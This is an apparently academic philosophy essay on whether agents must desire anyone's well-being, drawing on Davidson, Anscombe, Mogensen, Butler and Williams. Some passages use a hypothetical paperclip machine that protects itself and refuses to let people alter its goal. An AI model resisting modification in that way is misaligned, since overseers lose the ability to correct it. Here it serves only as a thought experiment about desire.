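Suppose a player values developing his skill at 10 and winning at 2. If he plays fairly, he has a 0.8 chance of developing his skill and a 0.5 chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, or 9. If he unnerves his opponent, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, and the expected value is only 2.8. He will therefore play fairly. Myers might say that valuing winning at 2 still gives the player some reason to unnerve people, whereas the player feels none. But a Humean can set the value of winning at 0, so that the player wants to win only as a means to becoming skilful.

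Myers thinks the player wants the skill because he believes it is good, while the Humean thinks that believing it is good is just a way of wanting it. Everything the player does in the game is consistent with both views, so the chess example does not establish the premise Myers needs. Ludwig also argues that Davidson was a Humean about desire. In 1978, for instance, Davidson wrote that a cook who wants to improve a stew would naturally express that desire by saying that improving it is desirable.

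Even if our desires do depend on our normative beliefs, Ludwig doubts that an interpreter has to find those beliefs mostly true. When we judge that it is wrong to stick pins in people, we see that the pins hurt and apply a principle against causing needless harm. We do not detect wrongness the way we detect a rabbit. Other people might use a word much as we use "wrong", to mark what they will not do, but apply it on quite different principles, and we could still work out what they meant.

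Ludwig also imagines a group of sociopaths who move to an island and organise their society to suit themselves. Their children are sociopaths too, and after some generations the islanders have lost most of our moral vocabulary. He thinks we would have no great difficulty understanding them if we met them again, although the only normative beliefs we would share would be about prudence and about what to believe on the evidence.

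If he is right, agents do not have to share our moral values. But prudence is an important exception, because a prudent person normally cares how her own life goes. The island is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that every agent must care about others than against the claim that every agent must want someone's life to go well. A defender of Davidson could also say that the islanders are easy to understand only because we picture them eating, building houses and planning for the winter, and so wanting many of the things we want. That defender would give up the idea that agents must share our moral values but keep the idea that they need enough ordinary desires of one kind or another.

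### Correct values, or only familiar ones?

Even if an interpreter and an agent must share many values, Davidson still has to show that those values are correct. Lillehammer finds an argument for this in Davidson's remarks about shared criteria. To judge that something is just, a person must have the concept of justice, and everyone who has that concept accepts the same criteria for applying it. So if two people disagree about whether a tax is just, either one of them has made a mistake about the tax or they are using different concepts. People who knew all the facts and understood each other would therefore agree.

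Lillehammer gives three reasons why they might not. First, criteria can themselves involve values, as when we ask whether a compliment would do someone good. Second, there may be more than one reasonable way to extend a concept to an unusual case. Third, people who fully understand the word "justice" still argue about its criteria. We could say that they have different concepts, but they would still have to decide which one to act on when settling on a tax.

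Davidson conceded part of this when he described fairness, justice and social welfare as remote from the values that make agents intelligible, and he expected people to go on disagreeing about them. According to Lillehammer, the argument works best for formal values, such as being consistent, taking all of one's evidence into account and doing what one judges best overall. We could hardly make sense of someone who had none of these. But an agent could have all of them and still want almost anything, such as to make as many paperclips as possible.

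Susan Hurley, a philosopher influenced by Davidson, developed a more detailed version of the view in 1989. In a passage Lillehammer quotes, she says that values constrain interpretation "at the level of pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but may be outweighed by other reasons. For example, a man may have to choose between telling a friend a painful truth and sparing the friend's feelings. On Hurley's view, an interpreter may have to see this as a conflict between honesty and kindness, but need not suppose that the man resolves it correctly. What he ought to do overall depends on which theory best shows how such values fit together, and Hurley did not claim to have found a unique theory of that kind.

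Hurley's version can therefore make sense of people who choose badly, as long as they choose between recognisable goods. It is less clear how her view would apply to the paperclip machine. Tastes need not be correct to be intelligible, and Lillehammer gives the example of preferring ice cream to pickled eels, which seems rationally arbitrary. But food is at least the sort of thing that people enjoy. To use Hurley's view against the machine, we would need to explain why a desire for paperclips could not be a taste of this kind.

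Other philosophers never required interpreters to find people right. In the 1970s, Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, on which interpreters should make the relations among someone's beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like their own as possible. Like Lewis's version of charity, it lets us ascribe to Karl the mistakes we would have made ourselves. Applied to desires, the principle supports ascribing only values like the interpreter's. An interpreter who enjoyed cruelty would expect others to enjoy it, and the principle would not imply that she was wrong.

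This would make the core-desires claim parochial. If the paperclip machine shared none of our desires, we might be unable to understand it, but another machine like it might understand it very well. Concluding that the machine wanted nothing would be a mistake, like concluding that people whose language we can't learn are only making noises. Lewis's point that we can hardly go by opinions we don't hold is a good reason to use our own values when we interpret someone, but not to think that our values determine which things are agents.

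Davidson has a better reply if, as Ludwig reads him, any speaker must be interpretable by any other. Two machines could not then understand each other unless we could also understand them. But this reply depends on the disputed claim that thought is public, and even if every speaker could interpret every other, they might not all share a core of desires. Suppose that two agents can understand each other if they have one desire in common. Ann wants comfort and knowledge, Ben wants knowledge and friendship, and Cara wants friendship and comfort. Any two of them can understand each other, but all three have no desire in common.

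### The holistic account

Lillehammer thinks that Davidson's "basic" values are best understood as the central ones in a network. Some matter more to interpretation than others, but none is completely immune to revision. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants to collect saucers of mud, a desire much like the craving that Lewis called unintelligible. Lillehammer argues that Davidson could allow for such a person, as long as the person's other attitudes were coherent and generally responded to the world as we take it to be. Having too many desires like this and too few of the usual ones would make someone unintelligible.

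With *n* core desires on the list and a threshold of *k*, as before, the holistic account consists of two claims:

- Every possible interpretable agent has at least *k* of the desires on the list.
- For each desire on the list, there could be an interpretable agent that lacked it.

An agent must have at least *k* core desires and must also be reasonably coherent. The list and the threshold are a way of spelling out Davidson's holism, but we should not credit him with any view about whether well-being belongs on the list.

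### A model with five desires

As an illustration, suppose that there are exactly five core desires and that an agent needs any three of them:

1. that its own life go well now
2. that its own life go well in the future
3. that a companion's life go well
4. to know what is going on around it
5. to do things skilfully

The first three are well-being desires. An agent with none of them would have at most two core desires, which is not enough, so every agent must want someone's life to go well, whether its own or another's. An agent that didn't care about itself could have the last three desires, and an agent that didn't care about anyone else could have every desire except wanting its companion's life to go well. In this model, the well-being requirement is true, but the self-regard and concern-for-others requirements are false.

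The earlier rule, that *n* − *w* must be less than *k*, applies to any group of *w* core desires. Here a group of three meets it, because 5 − 3 = 2 is less than 3, but a group of one does not, because 5 − 1 = 4. For agents to need some concern for others, at least three of the five desires would have to be other-regarding.

These results change if we draw up the list differently. We could split the desire for knowledge into a desire to know about one's surroundings and a desire to know about the past, or split the desire for a companion's well-being into desires for the well-being of a child, a friend and a stranger. It is also unclear whether the threshold should stay at three when the list gets longer. If an agent must still have at least 60 per cent of the desires on the list, it will need four out of six or five out of seven.

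| List | Desires on the list | Desires needed | Must an agent want someone's well-being? | Must it want another's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | Yes (5 − 3 = 2) | No (5 − 1 = 4) |
| Knowledge divided in two, same threshold | 6 | 3 | No (6 − 3 = 3) | No (6 − 1 = 5) |
| Knowledge divided in two, higher threshold | 6 | 4 | Yes (6 − 3 = 3) | No (6 − 1 = 5) |
| Companion divided into three, higher threshold | 7 | 5 | Yes (7 − 5 = 2) | Yes (7 − 3 = 4) |

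In the last row, concern for others has become compulsory only because we counted it three times, although we have learned nothing new about agents. The weak point of the holistic account is that it requires agents to have enough core desires without specifying when two desires are really one. How we count them can determine whether an agent could care about nobody.

We might try to avoid the problem by giving each desire a weight, so that dividing a desire would also divide its weight. This would suit Davidson's view that some values are more central than others, but we would still have to justify the weights. Suppose wanting one's own life to go well now has a weight of 3, the other four desires have a weight of 1 each, and an agent needs a total of 5. Without the first desire, an agent could reach only 4, so every agent would need that desire, which contradicts the second claim of the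 holistic account.

The model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an agent can lack one core desire and keep all the others. If we replaced the desire for skill with a desire for friendship, an agent that didn't want anyone else's life to go well might also be unable to want friendship, since wanting to be someone's friend seems to involve wanting things to go well for them. The agent would then lack two core desires instead of one, which would make it easier to show that agents need some concern for others.

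A defender of the holistic account could say that the counting shouldn't be taken literally, and that the real test is whether we can still make sense of an agent once we remove all its well-being desires. That is a better test, but applying it means examining particular agents and asking what their desires explain. We can't get the answer from the claim that agents need enough core desires. If the only values every agent must share are the formal ones that survive Lillehammer's and Ludwig's criticisms, the list contains no well-being desires. Then *w* is 0, and an agent could meet any threshold without wanting anyone's life to go well.

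## Must an agent want anyone's life to go well?

We can test the well-being requirement by imagining an agent that wants nobody's life to go well and checking whether its actions still make sense. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests a method. When someone acts intentionally, we can keep asking her why until her answer shows what she sees as good about the thing she wants. Anscombe called such an answer a desirability characterisation.

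Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, gives the example of someone pumping water. If he says he is doing it to send the water another mile south, we still want to know why it should go south, but if he says it will reach children who have no other clean water, we have nothing left to ask. The title refers to the view that we do things intentionally only if we take them to be good in some way.

### Why well-being looks indispensable

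If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't tell us what he would get out of having it, we can't make sense of his desire. Anscombe thought the same of someone who finds every green book in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and explains that he just thought he would.

Quinn's man who turns on radios is a similar case. He doesn't want to listen to anything, doesn't enjoy turning the radios on, and doesn't believe that doing so leads to anything good. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, quotes Quinn's verdict that the man's state may help to explain causally what he does but "does not make the act sensible".

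These cases suggest an argument:

1. A desire makes sense of what an agent does only if we can see something good about its object.
2. When we look for what is good about the things agents want, we nearly always find that they are good for someone.
3. So if an agent wanted nobody's life to go well, nearly everything it did would be like turning on radios.

Much of everyday life supports line 2. We cook, earn money, lock our doors and call our friends for somebody's good. A defender of the requirement can also explain many apparent exceptions. We understand stamp collecting, for example, because we know people enjoy it. Filling an album would look rather like turning on radios if collectors didn't enjoy the hunt or each other's company and couldn't sell the stamps.

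But "nearly everything" is not enough to show that *every* agent wants someone's life to go well. For that, the defender has to say that no desire makes sense unless it connects with someone's good.

### Ends that need not be good for anyone

Anscombe did not go that far. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her as holding that the good an agent sees in a thing "must really be one of the many forms of good". Several of these forms are not obviously good for anyone. A mathematician may want to know whether a conjecture is true, even though the answer is useless and the work makes her miserable. Barrett allows that someone can want beauty to exist without wanting it for anyone's sake. A woman may keep a promise to her dead brother because she thinks she ought to. Her case would fit the philosopher Alex Gregory's account of the guise of reasons, the view that we want to do only what we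 believe we have reason to do.

Or take Otto, who wants all forty stamps in a series. He no longer enjoys collecting, and he plans to lock the album away where nobody will see it. His desire is odd, but we can easily understand why he bids for the fortieth stamp and ignores a more valuable one from another series.

The mathematician checks her work for errors, which makes sense only if she wants the truth. A defender might say that she really wants the pleasure of finding out, but if pleasure were all she wanted, a convincing mistake would satisfy her as well as a proof.

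The defender could say instead that we understand the mathematician only because we know how knowledge can enrich a life. That may be true, but it is a fact about us. An interpreter who had never enjoyed learning anything might find her baffling, but it wouldn't follow that she wants anyone's life to go well.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, doubts that even wanting a saucer of mud is unintelligible. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a riverbank, and we work out which from what people usually want. We have no such guide when a man says he wants a saucer of mud. If he adds that he wants someone to bring him one and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, which is why we think he is weird. Lenman therefore distinguishes understanding what someone wants from understanding why anyone would want it.

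To predict what this man will do, we only need to know what he wants. He will take the mud if we offer it, and if we don't, he will go out to the garden with a saucer. But an interpretation also has to make sense of what he does. If that means seeing some appeal in what someone is ultimately after, the man with the mud fails and the mathematician passes. If it only means seeing how someone's actions serve their ends, both pass. An agent doesn't have to want anyone's well-being on either reading.

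Lenman also thinks the desire to turn on a radio becomes intelligible when we add other desires. In his example, the man expects to enjoy the music, he would regret living without pleasure, and he knows that people tend to dislike those who never have any fun. A defender will notice that these additions mostly concern the man's own good, but the desire would also be intelligible if he were compiling an exact record of which radios in the city still work.

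Velleman (1992) rejects line 1 altogether in *The Guise of the Good*, an earlier paper with the same title as Tenenbaum's. Young children want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting. Velleman also complains that philosophers describe only earnest agents and leave out those who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". He accepts that belief aims at the truth, because we adjust our beliefs to the evidence in a way that we don't adjust our fantasies. But he finds no similar reason to say that desire aims at the good. In his view it aims only at what seems attainable, so we can't desire what seems impossible, though we can wish for it.

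Tenenbaum replies that things can appear good to us even when we believe they are not. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. Doing so looks good to him even though he knows it isn't, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. In Anscombe's account, even Satan sees something good in evil, because he values the freedom of a will that refuses to submit.

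If Velleman is right, the argument for the well-being requirement fails at line 1. If Tenenbaum is right, line 1 may be true, but it covers so many ends that it gives the requirement little support. For example, a rebel like Satan might value his freedom while knowing that it made his life miserable.

### Wanting, benefiting and surviving

Much of the appeal of the requirement may come from running together four different things:

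- *Having a desire.* Otto wants the fortieth stamp.
- *Benefiting from its satisfaction.* Otto's life goes better if he gets the stamp.
- *Wanting to benefit.* Otto wants his life to go better.
- *Wanting to survive as a means.* Otto wants to live until the auction.

Only wanting to benefit is a well-being desire, and only if Otto wants to benefit for its own sake. The others can occur without it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, points out that health and happiness are good for human infants, although infants don't seem able to value them. Medicine can benefit a baby who wants only to spit it out. Barrett discusses a case of Parfit's in which a man talks to a stranger on a train and comes to want her illness cured. If she recovers and he never hears of it, he has got what he wanted, but his life seems no better for it.

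We can find out which of these desires Otto has by making him offers. The table assumes that he has only one final desire and that a cure would give him years worth living.

| Offer | If he wants only the complete set | If he wants only his own life to go well |
|---|---|---|
| A pill that would improve his life more than finishing the set, but end his interest in stamps | Refuses | Accepts |
| The fortieth stamp, at the price of years of loneliness | Accepts | Refuses |
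| A cure for a fatal illness, before the set is complete | Accepts | Accepts |
| The same cure, once the set is complete and safe | Doesn't care | Accepts |

If Otto wants only the set, he will fight for his life until the auction is over and then stop caring whether he survives. Anyone who saw only the fight might easily conclude that he cared about himself. Even a final desire to survive would not quite be a desire for well-being, since someone could want to stay alive without caring how well their life went.

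A cat wants its paw to stop hurting, but it presumably has no idea of its life as a whole. If a desire for well-being required that idea, cats would be a counterexample to the claim that every agent must have such a desire, since we can explain much of what cats do by what they want. Defenders of the claim should therefore count the cat's desire as a desire for well-being, because freedom from pain is part of a good life for a cat.

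But the requirement becomes too easy to meet if the defender counts every desire for something that is in fact part of a good life. If knowledge is itself part of a good life, the mathematician would have a well-being desire even though she never thinks about anyone's good. The better rule is that she has one only if she wants the knowledge for someone's sake. The cat plausibly wants relief for the cat's own sake, though it is hard to know how we would check.

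### Desire theories of well-being

Desire theory does not by itself prove the defender right. Even if getting the stamp he wants is what makes Otto's life go well, it doesn't follow that he wants his life to go well, just as it didn't follow for the paperclip machine. A man may want to drink what is in a glass without wanting to drink poison, even though the glass contains poison.

An agent that accepted the desire theory could still aim to make paperclips without aiming to have more of its desires come true. Suppose the paperclip machine can go on making a modest number of paperclips, or we can alter it to want staples instead, which it could make in enormous numbers. It would let us alter it if it wanted more of its desires to come true, but if it just wants paperclips, it will refuse because there would be fewer of them.

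If well-being is getting what one wants, an agent's desires also could not all be for its own well-being. An agent that wanted only to have its desires satisfied would have nothing specific to pursue. It would first have to want something else, such as stamps.

Critics also doubt that getting what we want always benefits us, an objection philosophers call the scope problem. The man on the train wanted the stranger to recover, and many of us want distant wars to end, but these outcomes seem to lie outside our own well-being. Barrett's solution builds on the point that we can want the same thing for different people's sakes. On the usual account, an agent *A* wants an object *x* with a certain strength *s*. Barrett adds a target *t*, the person for whose sake *A* wants *x*, and writes the desire as *D*(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*). Some desires may have no target, as when you want a friend's child to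 be safe but for nobody's sake. Barrett proposes that something is good for you to the extent that you want it for your own sake. If Otto wants the complete set for nobody's sake, then on this theory getting it does him no good in itself.

Heathwood's solution depends on distinguishing two senses of "want". He borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing to go for a walk in the country when a note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression. With a sinking heart, he goes to see the man. He most wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, since that is what he chooses, but only the walk attracts him.

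Heathwood thinks that getting what we want benefits us only when we want it in this sense, that is, when we are attracted to it. That explains why the visit is a sacrifice, and why Parfit's imaginary addict gains nothing from his drug, though he wakes every morning with a strong desire for an injection he does not enjoy. The desire need not be about yourself. If your heart is set on your team winning, its victory is good for you, even though you wanted the victory and not the benefit.

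For the well-being requirement, we have to decide which kind of wanting counts. Gosling's visitor seems to want his acquaintance to feel better, at least in the behavioural sense, and that is enough to explain and predict the visit. The man who turns on radios also has a behavioural desire, but the defender says his makes no sense. Unlike him, the visitor has what he takes to be a good reason to go. So the defender should allow that an agent can want someone's well-being without warmth, as long as it sees some reason to care.

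### Grass, Tuesdays and paperclips

The philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. We can interpret him fairly easily, since he solves the problems for money, needs the money to live, and spends his life counting. If he counts to enjoy himself, he also has a well-being desire. If he would go on counting without enjoying it, we need to know what he finds worthwhile about it.

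Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that getting something we want benefits us if and only if we could say what is desirable about it. Someone who watches the sunset because the colours are gorgeous meets this condition, but someone who can only say that he was brought up to watch it does not. Bruckner agrees with the philosopher Sharon Street that we should put little trust in our intuitions about people with eccentric desires until we have imagined those people in depth.

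The grass-counter might tell us that he wants to know how many blades there are, or that he wants an exact record of every lawn in the city. We would then understand what he saw in counting, even though he hadn't mentioned anyone's good. So the defender can't assume that, once we fill in the details, the grass-counter will always turn out either to want enjoyment or to make no sense.

Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays still meets the well-being requirement, because he cares about the other six days and minds what is happening to him when a Tuesday arrives. We could extend his indifference to Wednesdays, then Thursdays, until he cared nothing about his future. He would still snatch his hand off a hot stove, and we would still understand why. If we also took away his concern for the present, a defender of the requirement could say that he was only reacting, not acting, when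 he moved his hand. This is a reasonable reply about creatures that feel pain, but it leaves open whether agents that feel no pain must meet the requirement.

The paperclip machine may be one of those. Its behaviour is easy to predict and, in Lenman's terms, we understand perfectly well what it wants. Lenman imagines a creature that wants only to go on eating plankton. He doubts that such a creature would form the idea of a reason, but he doesn't deny that it has a desire. The machine has a richer pattern of desires, because its one final desire gives rise to many instrumental ones, for wire, scrap and its own continued existence.

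As described, the machine has no well-being desire. It protects itself from damage, but so did Otto before the auction, and the machine would melt itself down if the last paperclips had to come from its own casing. Perhaps it must regard paperclips as good, since otherwise it would be like the man with the radios. But it could think the world better for containing paperclips without thinking them good for anybody.

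The defender's best reply is to deny that the machine wants anything. The machine finds new ways to reach its goal when the old ones fail, which the man with the radios need not do, but the defender can say that this isn't enough to make its behaviour intelligible. But the machine also lacks final desires for knowledge, beauty, skill and friendship. Even if we agreed that it wanted nothing, we couldn't tell whether that was because it didn't care about well-being or because it didn't care about almost anything. In the earlier model, an agent needed three of the five core desires, and the machine would have none.

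A fairer test would remove the well-being desires and leave the rest, as with a machine that looks after an observatory on an empty planet. It wants to know how stars form, to keep accurate records and to draw beautiful maps, all for their own sakes, and it doesn't expect anyone to read the records or maps. It grinds a new lens when one cracks and corrects errors in old charts. It repairs itself only so that the work can continue. We can see what it is doing and what is worthwhile about it, so it seems interpretable, even though it wants nobody's life to go well. A defender could object that, without realizing it, we are imagining that the machine feels curious and proud. But those feelings wouldn't give it a well-being desire unless it also wanted to have them for its own sake.

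### Depression and apathy

Many people with severe depression still want someone's life to go well, although they may seem not to. They often lose interest in almost everything they used to enjoy, and some want to die. But many still want their suffering to stop, and some feel guilty about burdening their families, which would be hard to explain if they didn't care about them. A depressed father may get his children dressed for school although nothing about the morning appeals to him. In Heathwood's terms, he wants to dress them behaviourally without being attracted to doing it. He is interpretable, and he has at least one well-being desire.

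Clinical apathy, a marked loss of motivation, is a harder case. It can follow a stroke or accompany Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, sometimes without low mood. In extreme cases, patients with damage deep in the brain may sit for hours doing nothing when left alone, though they can answer questions and carry out tasks when asked. These patients are interpretable when they act, since they answer questions because they have understood them. It is much less clear whether they still want their lives to go well.

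A defender can say that the patient still has the desire but it no longer moves him to act. Mogensen says something similar about Stan, a burnt-out lawyer who thinks he should live in a small town near his family but feels nothing at the prospect. Stan may still be disposed to warm to the idea, but exhaustion hides the disposition. But if we say this about every patient, it is hard to see what could show that someone had lost the desire.

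Apathy doesn't refute the requirement either. The patients who seem to want least for themselves and others also seem to want least of everything else, and they leave an interpreter with less behaviour to explain. A counterexample would be someone who had lost all concern for well-being but still pursued other things, as the machine at the observatory does.

### Agents with no well-being of their own

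Mogensen describes an agent called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges fairly accurately what is worth doing, acts on her judgements and knows enough about the world to act well. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen takes all this to be enough to make her autonomous, and then argues that she might have no well-being:

1. Only a being that can have affective states, such as emotions, moods, and pleasant or painful sensations, can be better or worse off.
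2. An agent can meet all the conditions for being autonomous without being able to have affective states.
3. So an autonomous agent might be unable to be better or worse off.

Hedonists accept line 1, and so should desire theorists who agree with Heathwood that only genuine attraction counts. Many items on objective lists, such as loving relationships, also involve feeling. Mogensen's more general reason for line 1 is that what is good for someone can't leave her entirely unmoved. Mogensen thinks that if Stan had plenty of energy but became glum whenever he visited the small town, he would be wrong to think living there was good for him. Fanciullo defends a similar condition, that something is basically good for someone only if she has some positive feeling connected with it.

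Those who think knowledge is good for us whether or not we care about it will reject line 1. Mogensen replies that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence, not outright beliefs, and so might not know anything. He admits he can't raise similar doubts about every supposed good.

Mogensen supports line 2 by arguing that either a feeling or a belief about what is good can make an action intelligible. The man with the radios has neither. Artemis has the belief, so we can make sense of what she does even though she feels nothing. Mogensen also argues that we could wrong her by interfering with her choices, even if we could never harm her.

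If he is right, Artemis is strong evidence against the self-regard requirement. She has no well-being of her own and, since she judges accurately, won't believe she has any. But she does not refute the well-being requirement. If she sees a child in pain, she will presumably judge that the pain is bad and want it to stop. She would then have a cold but other-regarding desire.

To challenge the well-being requirement, we have to change Artemis's surroundings. Suppose that only beings like her exist and that they know they can't create any other kind. They study the stars, keep their promises and make things they judge to be beautiful. Nobody in their world can be better or worse off, so if Velleman is right that we can desire only what seems attainable, they have no well-being desires.

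A defender can reply that these beings would still help a suffering creature if one turned up, and that this readiness to help is enough. But they have that readiness only because Mogensen stipulated that they judge accurately what is worth doing. We could instead imagine that they saw nothing bad about suffering but were otherwise just as reasonable. In their own world, we would explain everything they did exactly as before. We would notice the difference only if the creature arrived and they went on studying the stars. That would be a terrible mistake, but we would still understand what they were doing and why.

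## From someone's well-being to the well-being of others

Suppose that the well-being requirement is true after all. It still wouldn't follow that every agent cares about someone else. If *W*(*a*, *p*) means that agent *a* has a final desire that person *p*'s life go well, we can write the two requirements like this:

- Well-being: for every agent *a*, there is some *p* such that *W*(*a*, *p*).
- Concern for others: for every agent *a*, there is some *p* other than *a* such that *W*(*a*, *p*).

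The well-being requirement allows *p* to be *a* in every case, so it could be true even if every agent cared only about itself. To reach the concern-for-others requirement, we need a further argument that no agent could care only about itself.

### Four things an agent might want

"Wanting someone to fare well" can mean at least four things. Suppose Iris works at a remote research station with Tom and three other people. All five are seriously ill, and Iris has to choose one of four plans for using the station's medicine. The table gives the probability of each result.

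| Plan | Iris recovers | Tom recovers | At least one person recovers | All five recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only Iris | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Treat only Tom | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Share out a weak drug that will cure exactly one person, though nobody knows which | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Try a new drug that will cure either everyone or no one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Iris wants only her own recovery, she will take the medicine, and if she wants only Tom's, she will give it to him. If she wants at least one person to recover, no matter who, she will share out the weak drug, because no other plan is certain to cure anybody. If she wants everyone to recover, she will try the new drug. She will also try it if she cares equally about each of the five, since it will cure 2.5 people on average and no other plan will cure more than one.

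Wanting Tom to recover for his own sake is clearly an other-regarding desire. So is wanting everyone to recover, since four of the five patients are people other than Iris. Wanting at least one person to recover, no matter who, is harder to classify. If Iris wants this, her desire would be satisfied if the weak drug happened to cure her and the other four died. But it would be equally satisfied if the drug cured a stranger and she died, which is hardly what we expect of an egoist's desire.

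### Malice

If Iris hates Tom, she may have a final desire that his life go badly. This desire is about his well-being, but it doesn't meet the concern-for-others requirement, and it isn't self-regarding either. In "Egoism and altruism", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams describes malice as a selfless desire that another person be harmed, whether or not the malicious person ever hears about the harm. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, thought that ruining oneself to destroy an enemy was just as disinterested as ruining oneself to save a friend.

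If Iris wants to hurt Tom badly, she has to know what is good for him. She may understand better than his friends do how much his work means to him, and she may nurse him through a fever so that he lives to see that work fail. Understanding and promoting someone's good is not enough for concern, because Iris could do both as a means to harming Tom.

The existence of malice is also evidence that people can want another's good for its own sake. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, cites Hume's observation that people pursue vengeance at the expense of their own comfort and safety. Moran argues that if we can want someone's harm for its own sake, it would be arbitrary to deny that we can want someone's good in the same way. This is a good argument that concern for others is possible, but it doesn't show that every agent must have it.

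### Psychological egoism and Butler's reply

Moran distinguishes three kinds of egoism. Psychological egoism is the view that all human final desires are self-regarding. Rational egoism is the view that we only have reason to pursue our own good. Conceptual egoism is the view that it makes no sense to suppose that anyone could be moved by anything but their own good. This last view is the opposite of the concern-for-others requirement, since it implies that no possible agent has an other-regarding desire.

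The usual argument for it is that whatever Iris does, she does because she wants to. If she treats Tom, she is satisfying a desire of her own, so she must be acting for her own satisfaction. Moran replies that this confuses the subject of a desire, the person who has it, with its object, the thing she wants. Iris is the subject of this desire, but its object is Tom's recovery. The word "satisfaction" is also ambiguous. Her desire is satisfied if Tom recovers, whereas Iris is satisfied if she feels pleased, and either can happen without the other.

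A more careful egoist could drop this argument and say that Iris treats Tom because she expects to feel better afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly defending egoism when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. He said he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day.

Butler replies by distinguishing self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections for things such as food, honour or a friend's good. He points out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food. Similarly, it seems Lincoln could lose his peace of mind over the piglets only if he already cared what happened to them.

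Sober (1992) argues that this doesn't refute hedonism, the form of egoism on which we ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Hedonism is a claim about why people want things, so a hedonist can accept Butler's premises about what they want. She can agree that we wouldn't enjoy food without wanting it, and add that we want it because we want pleasure. Similarly, Lincoln might have wanted to save the piglets only because the sight of them distressed him. But Tilley (2018) points out in *Butler's Stone* that Butler's argument does block a tempting inference to hedonism. The fact that someone got a warm feeling from helping doesn't show that she helped for the sake of that feeling.

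We saw earlier that an agent that wanted only to have its desires satisfied would have nothing specific to pursue. Butler thought the same of someone who wanted only to be happy, except that such a person could still try to avoid pain. Moran notes that the philosopher John Rawls made a similar point about altruism, that a perfect altruist can get what he wants only if somebody else wants something other than to help people. If everyone at the station wanted only for the others to get what they wanted, nobody would have anything to do.

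If Butler is right, an agent that can be happy needs some desires that are not for its own happiness, but these could be desires for food, music or stamps. Butler thought that benevolence was neither more opposed to self-love nor closer to it than love of the arts was. That is enough to answer someone who says benevolence is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that an agent who loves music must also love its neighbour.

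The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson give a different argument, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure will look after a child only while she believes this will please her more than the alternatives. A parent who wants the child to do well for its own sake doesn't need that belief, so her care can fail in fewer ways. They conclude that natural selection is unlikely to have made us pure egoists. Other philosophers dispute this, and even if the argument works, it is about creatures that evolved to raise young.

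### Desires that are not about oneself

Williams gives a more exact account of what an egoist lacks. He rewrites every desire in the form "I want that *p*", where *p* describes what would satisfy it. In an I-desire, *p* has to mention the person who has the desire, as in "I want that I get some money". An egoist can also have non-I desires, such as wanting Smith to pay money into the bank, but only because satisfying them would serve some I-desire. The egoist lacks basically non-I desires, which do not depend on an I-desire in this way.

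Some people suspect that there are no such desires, because when we want something we also want to know that it has happened. Williams imagines an old rationalist whose daughter wants to become a nun. He loves her and wants her to have the life she wants, but he can't bear the thought of her as a nun. So he wants her to become one without him finding out.

Williams also describes a test that we can apply to Lincoln. Suppose someone with the power to alter Lincoln's beliefs offers him two options:

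- The piglets will live, but in a few minutes he will believe that they drowned.
- The piglets will drown, but in a few minutes he will believe that they are safe.

Lincoln should let them drown if he wants only peace of mind, but he has a reason to choose a miserable afternoon if he wants them to live for their own sake. Nobody can run this test on real people, though psychologists have designed experiments with a similar purpose.

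Basically non-I desires, such as malice or the desire for a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral, need not be kind. But suppose a man wants Mary to be looked after, and would want this even in a world where he didn't exist. He acts on the thought that Mary needs help, not on the thought that she needs help and he happens to want her to have it. Williams thinks the reasoning of an altruist, who cares about more people, has the same structure.

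He therefore thinks the main step is from caring about oneself to caring about someone else. Moving from Mary to people in general is a smaller change in thinking, although many people never make it. Morality may require both steps, but caring about Mary is enough to meet the concern-for-others requirement. Williams argues that no purely rational process can force anyone to take either step. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher James Rachels comes to a similar conclusion. He holds that most of us value human welfare for its own sake and need no further reason to help people, but that further argument won't help if someone really doesn't care.

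### Nagel's argument from prudence

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970), in *The Possibility of Altruism*, tried to show that reason does require concern for others. What he calls pure altruism occurs when one person's interest directly influences what another does, simply because that interest is in itself a reason for the other to act. We can set out a simplified version of his argument using Iris:

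1. Iris has a reason now to prevent pain that she will feel next year, whatever she happens to want at the moment.
2. She has this reason because the present is only one time among others that are equally real.
3. Similarly, Iris is only one person among others who are equally real.
4. So if her pain gives her a reason to act, it must give everyone a reason to act.
5. Tom's pain must therefore give Iris a reason to act.

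In line 4, Nagel moves from what he calls subjective reasons to objective ones. As the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains it, Nagel thinks that if something is good for me, we have to regard my having it as good absolutely, so that it makes a claim on everybody. According to Nagel, if Iris refuses to take this step, she is implicitly a solipsist, someone who treats herself as the only conscious being in the world.

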